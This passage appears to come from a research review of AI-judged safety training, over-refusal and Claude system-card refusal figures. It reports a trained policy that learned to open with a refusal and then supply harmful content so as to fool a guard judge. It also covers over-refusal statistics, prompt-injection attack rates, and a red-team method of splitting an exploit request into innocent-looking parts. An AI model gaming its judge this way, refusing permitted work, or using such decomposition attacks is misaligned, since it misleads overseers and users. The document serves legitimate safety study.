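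GRPO's normalization explains part of the difference. Suppose Jev gives four replies harm probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. With yes-or-no verdicts, all four pass and get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. With probabilities, the last reply gets a reward of 0.60 against an average of 0.86, which normalizes to −1.70, and training makes it less likely. In the Llama runs, 92% of the groups of replies to harmful prompts provided no training signal under yes-or-no rewards, compared with 70–75% under the plain probability reward. Bai and colleagues had also found that soft labels worked better than hard ones. The missing signal explains why training was weaker, but not why the harm moved toward Jev's blind spot. The increase in harm was statistically clear only on medical and mental-health prompts, and a second reference judge did not confirm it there.

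### The refusal shortcut appears in training

The researchers also trained Llama with WildGuard as the judge. In Feng and colleagues' test, a short refusal sentence fooled WildGuard more often than any other guard, and the policy appears to have learned to exploit the same weakness. Replies that WildGuard confidently passed but that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model used as the second reference, labeled harmful rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of all replies in one run. They also rose in the other run, but not significantly. Most of these replies opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

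Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe, so a developer who used it as the only outside check would have seen no problem. HarmBench attack success had fallen to 4.0% and 6.3%. No person checked these replies, so the finding depends on gpt-oss having judged them correctly.

Human labels from the runs with Jev make its blind spot look smaller. Two annotators read 200 replies from late in training. Of the 60 that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful". The annotators often disagreed (a kappa of 0.21), and they never both called the same confidently passed reply harmful. Some of the apparent shared blind spot may therefore consist of replies that people also find hard to classify.

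Stronger judges did not help much with these cases. Ten of the confidently passed replies had a final label of harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of the ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one.

Using a second judge during training had its own drawback. When GPT-4o mini scored the replies on which Jev was uncertain, Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench ended at 49.7% and 39.3%, with no clear gain in safety over Jev alone. In the human-labeled sample, GPT-4o mini had flagged 58.1% of the harmless replies in that uncertain range. Training on such verdicts gives a policy an incentive to avoid anything near the boundary.

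### Labels computed from fixed rules

Mu and colleagues used fitted weights to combine the grader's answers. Lyu and Rahmani used fixed rules, so that anyone can trace a label to the observations behind it. Llama 3.3 70B records ten attributes of a request and reply, including the topic, whether the request asks for a method or for steps, and whether the reply refuses. Eight rules then grade the reply. The main ones are:

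- On an everyday topic, refusing is unjustified.
- On a sensitive topic, if the request asks for a method or steps, refusing is justified and a substantive answer is harmful.
- On a sensitive topic, if the request asks for neither and has an educational, historical or fictional framing, refusing is unjustified.

A fixed ranking turns two grades into a preference. A helpful answer comes first, followed by a justified refusal, a partial answer, an unjustified refusal and a harmful answer.

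The shopkeeper's question shows a gap in the rules. Its topic is illegal activity, but it asks for no procedure and has none of the three framings. No rule covers either a refusal or a full answer, so the pair drops out of the training data. If the labeling model misread the question as a request for a method, the refusal would win. On 182 requests with a clear human verdict, the model labeled 43 as asking for step-by-step instructions when people had not, and it missed none that people had identified. Fixed rules make such errors easier to find but do not prevent them.

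Training Gemma 4 12B on all 465 labels gave nearly the same result as the 443-pair run described earlier. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 45.2% to 40.8%, and refusal of toxic prompts fell by about one percentage point. A program counted refusals by searching for refusal phrases, so the evaluation did not rely on a judge's opinion, but this method could not measure whether an answer was useful or harmful.

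Over-refusal ended about five points higher with the direct judge's labels than with the rule-based labels, and only the rule-based labels reduced it. This is surprising because the judge's labels favored answering more often. A helpful answer was the preferred reply in 430 of the 443 pairs under the judge's labels and in 357 under the rules. Most of the disagreements were over requests for a method, where the rules favored a refusal and the judge favored the answer.

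Counting how often labels favor refusing is therefore a poor way to predict what a model will learn from them. Perhaps the rule-based labels taught the model to distinguish between requests because they included clear examples of both requests to refuse and requests to answer. A model trained on labels that nearly always favor the answer could instead learn some other difference between the replies, such as style. The experiment did not test this explanation.

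A judge's reading of a request can depend on the reply shown with it. In an earlier version, the labeling model reread the request with each reply, and in 291 of 481 pairs it described the same request differently. Having the model read each request once, without a reply, reversed 65 of the 465 labels and reduced over-refusal in the trained model by 3.0 points. The new instructions also differed in other ways, so the single reading may not account for the whole effect. A self-judge that sees the request and reply together could also misread the request because of the reply.

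### Rewarding harmful thoughts and safe answers

Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that a model's reasoning about safety often just confirms a decision it would have made anyway. A model that avoids considering any unsafe interpretation may refuse before it finds the harmless one. They trained SEAR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to explore harmful possibilities in its reasoning and then give a safe answer.

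On harmful prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API scores the two parts separately. If $h$ is its highest harm score for a piece of text, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min(h_{\text{reasoning}},\, 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - h_{\text{answer}}.$$

The cap of 0.3 removes any reward for reasoning that is more harmful than necessary. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general reward model's score and GPT-5 mini's judgment of whether the model refused. All of these judges remained separate from the policy.

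Two simpler designs failed. When the researchers applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole output, the reasoning kept growing more harmful after the answers had become safe, and replies to harmless prompts became less helpful. When they skipped outputs whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately solved both problems. A reply with harmful reasoning and a safe answer then earned a reward for each, and training could strengthen one without weakening the other.

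Kim and Kumar compared models by $\sqrt{(s^2+c^2)/2}$, where $s$ is the share of attacks resisted and $c$ is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered. SEAR scored 0.930. A model trained the same way but rewarded only for its answers scored 0.892, and one trained with the rewards added together scored 0.910. TARS-7B, a larger model from earlier work, scored 0.909.

This average measures a trade-off poorly, because squaring favors the higher number. A model that refuses everything would score 0.71, slightly above one that resists 70% of attacks and answers 70% of harmless prompts. A gain of two to four points could therefore come mostly from resisting attacks.

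A further test inserted harmful sentences at the start of the model's reasoning. On one set of prompts, SEAR's answers then scored 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.894 when training added the rewards together and 0.869 when it rewarded only the answer. The Moderation API supplied both these scores and the training reward, so part of SEAR's small lead may reflect what that judge accepts. SEAR also makes harmful text more common in the reasoning, which matters if users can read it.

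### What self-judging adds

Most of the errors in these experiments can occur without a self-judge. Over-refusal rose under Jev, and it was worst under human labels that contained too few bad refusals. It also rose on disguised harmless prompts in Self-RedTeam, which used a fixed judge. A guard with the refusal shortcut has it regardless of who wrote the replies. Any judge can misread a request, and when refusals earn reward easily, they can spread to similar requests.

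A fixed separate judge prevents changes in the policy from changing the standard used to score it. This feedback is clearest in majority voting. A judge that updates with the policy can also develop errors that were absent when developers tested it.

Separate judges change too, but developers can see when it happens. When TypeSafe released a new version of Jev, Lee, Moon and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98–99% of the items, and the new one confidently missed 29 harmful replies, compared with 30 for the old one. In a self-judging loop, every update produces a new judge, so developers would have to repeat this check after every round.

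A frozen copy of the policy falls between these cases. It shares the policy's mistakes from the beginning, but those mistakes cannot grow. A direct test would train the same model on the same prompts with the current policy, a frozen copy, or an unrelated model of equal accuracy as the judge. No published experiment appears to have done this. Comparing the current policy with the frozen copy would measure the effect of a changing standard, and comparing the frozen copy with the unrelated model would measure the effect of shared mistakes. Each version would need many runs, since two seeds under the same fixed judge ended 44 points apart on OR-Bench.

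## Refusal rates of successive Claude models

Most of the experiments above trained small models for a few rounds. Anthropic's Claude models are widely used and provide a longer record. The company has trained them with AI feedback since 2023, and it publishes refusal figures in system cards, the testing reports that accompany its releases.

### What Claude does in its own training

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. It describes at length the values and behavior Anthropic wants, whereas the 2022 experiment used short principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls its own role in training crucial and lists several Claude models among its authors.

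In its announcement, Anthropic explained that Claude uses the constitution to make data that Anthropic can use to train future versions. Claude writes material that helps models understand the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, and replies in line with the constitution's values. Claude also ranks possible replies.

When Claude ranks a refusal above an answer, the preference label comes from a model related to the one in training, which is self-judging in the broad sense. Anthropic's description mentions future versions, which suggests that an earlier model ranks replies for a later one. The judge would then change between generations but could stay fixed within each. The description does not specify which model does the ranking, how many rankings involve refusals, or how much weight they carry relative to human feedback. The news article *Behold Mythos!* lists the training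 data and methods for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training summary for the November 2026 models.

Comparing models from before and after January 2026 would not reveal the constitution's effect either, because Anthropic had already used an earlier version in training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce that version in late 2025, after which Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed its use in training.

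### The figures and the changing tests

Anthropic reports two main rates. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful or policy-violating requests that the model responds to without facilitating the harm. This is not a refusal rate, because safe redirections also count as harmless. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests about sensitive subjects that the model refuses.

The earliest harmless rates in the table are from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. The Opus 4.5 rates are from *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on that model's card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 introduced harder safeguard tests. For the later Mythos Preview, Anthropic added an illegal drugs category, split one category and merged two others, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of that model's card.

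A single new category can noticeably change the total. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of the requests about drugs. Later cards cover 16 policy areas, and if they count equally, a 25% failure rate in one area lowers the total by about 1.6 points, which is more than the 1.4-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

The last two groups of percentages come from Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 and describe models with no system prompt. For Opus 5.5, the table paraphrases the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Only rows from the same card are comparable.

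| System card | Model | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 | 97.27% | – |
| Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | – |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | – | 0.13% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.05% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Mythos Preview (categories changed) | Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Mythos Preview (categories changed) | Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0.41% |
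| Mythos Preview (categories changed) | Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |
| Opus 5 (tests updated) | Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Opus 5 (tests updated) | Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Opus 5 (tests updated) | Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 (tests updated) | Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 (tests updated) | Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 (tests updated) | Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% |
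| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Slightly below Opus 5 | Rare |

Figures for the same model can shift between cards even when no category is added. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Fable 5 had a harmless response rate of 98.51% in the Opus 5 card and 99.54% in the Fable 5.1 card, an apparent drop of more than two thirds in its share of harmful replies. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations.

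### More detail, fewer flat refusals

Among models tested in the same card, newer ones often have lower harmless response rates. Most of the drop from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use, and Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. Judges often disagree about such replies, so a more lenient grader might find a much smaller drop.

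A change in the style of refusals may have contributed. Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5 more often discussed why a request was a problem, where Opus 4.8 would have declined flatly. Bai and colleagues wanted something close to this when they set out to replace evasive refusals. But when Opus 5 refused to help with a campaign of fake social media posts, it explained so much that a user could have learned what platforms look for.

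The system prompt had a larger effect than switching models did within any one system card. Adding claude.ai's system prompt cut Fable 5.1's share of harmful replies from 5.3% to 0.5% and raised its over-refusal rate from zero to 0.34%, with no training between the two measurements. A refusal rate measured on the chat service is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned from anyone's rankings.

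Reviewers also saw Fable 5.1 sometimes relax a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. In tests on elections, it generally kept refusing when a simulated user reframed the same request. But it described how to build a list of supporters with fabricated identities while declining to build one itself. These observations are qualitative, but they bear on whether models give up justified refusals under pressure, a question the sycophancy experiments left open.

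### Resistance to attacks

The cards contain no single jailbreak score that covers every generation. The closest comparable figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Resisting it means ignoring those instructions while doing the user's task, which is a different skill from refusing a user. The table gives attack success rates from Anthropic's Opus 5 card, measured with the models reasoning before they act and without extra safeguards.

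| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Coding, per attempt | 7.03% | 0.45% | 0.31% | 0.56% |
| Computer use, per attempt | 7.14% | 0.82% | 2.25% | 0.54% |
| Web browsing, per attempt | 31.5% | 29.7% | 0.93% | 3.70% |

Opus 5 resisted these attacks far better than Opus 4.8 did, even though its harmless response rate on plain requests was 1.1 points lower. Some of the improvement in coding may be due to outdated attacks, because the security company Gray Swan had optimized its coding attacker against earlier models. In SEAS, defenders also looked much safer against old attackers than against current ones.

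Anthropic mostly reports jailbreak results for models with their safeguards on. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to write working exploits for known software flaws. The testers got none from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, they reached an exploit by splitting the task into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

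In tests with Anthropic's own automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded a grader for this comparison, then reran the older models. The scores can therefore be compared fairly within this card, but not with those in earlier cards.

### Measurements from outside Anthropic

The largest independent audit of refusals in 2026, by Al Hasan and Biswas, does not cover Claude. Its 7.1 million prompt-response pairs all come from open-weight models. Al Hasan and Biswas did compare successive generations of Llama and Qwen. Over-refusal on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, rose from 6.6% for Llama 2 7B to 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and stayed low across Qwen generations.

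The two tests show opposite trends for Llama. On XSTest, Llama 2 refused many harmless questions, while Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of them. The tests therefore do not settle whether the Llama family as a whole grew more cautious.

Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5's over-refusal rate was 0.01%, but outside testers found far more refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a testing company. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators counted refusals on about 35% of tasks.

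The two sets of figures describe different systems, because Anthropic tested the model without its production safeguards and the outside testers tested it with them. The safeguards pass certain requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, that they sometimes catch harmless requests, and reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Benchmarks with many science questions would trigger them more often.

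According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Users could therefore see more refusals from Fable than from Mythos, even though both had the same training, including any self-judging.

### Too many changes at once

Nobody can isolate the effect of self-judging from this series, because successive Claude models may differ in size, pretraining data, human feedback and the wording of the rules, as well as in who ranked their replies. Anthropic has not released a matching model trained without Claude's rankings. If each generation starts from a newly pretrained network, a habit of refusing would have to pass through the training data, whereas the worked examples of drift assumed that the shifted weights carried over.

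Anthropic's own corrections could also hide drift. The company measures both rates before a release, and the cards describe the final version. Before launching Fable 5.1, for instance, it rewrote part of the claude.ai system prompt after reviewers disliked some replies about self-harm. If over-refusal rose during training and developers then reduced it, the published rate could still be close to zero.

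### Whether over-refusal has to grow

Measured over-refusal rose from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.71% for Opus 4.6, then fell to 0.35% for Opus 4.8 and 0.09% for Opus 5. In early 2026, the rise could have looked like the start of compounding drift, although the tests changed along the way. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the same test.

If each new Opus model had multiplied the odds of refusing a harmless request by 1.65, as in the earlier example of a biased judge, the five steps from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5 would have raised over-refusal from 0.13% to about 1.6%, about 17 times the rate Anthropic measured for Opus 5. Over-refusal therefore does not have to grow from one generation to the next, even in a family whose models help rank replies for their successors.

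Refusal rates have risen between some successive Claude models. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports that on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. In the Opus 5 card's version of this test, Sonnet 5 refused 92% of malicious requests and succeeded on 92% of legitimate ones, while Opus 5 refused 89% and succeeded on nearly all. Opus 5.5 later moved further toward helping, with the highest rate of assistance on legitimate security tasks and the lowest rate of refusal on malicious ones of any model in its comparison.

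Fable 5.1 refused none of the prompts in the standard over-refusal test, so the test can no longer measure much improvement. Claude models still refuse some other harmless or debatable requests. Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of the standard benign prompts but 5.1% of the prompts in Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which include requests for a persuasive case for one side. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, refused 2.1% of the political prompts. A Claude model graded the responses, but models rarely disagree about plain refusals, so the decline is probably real.
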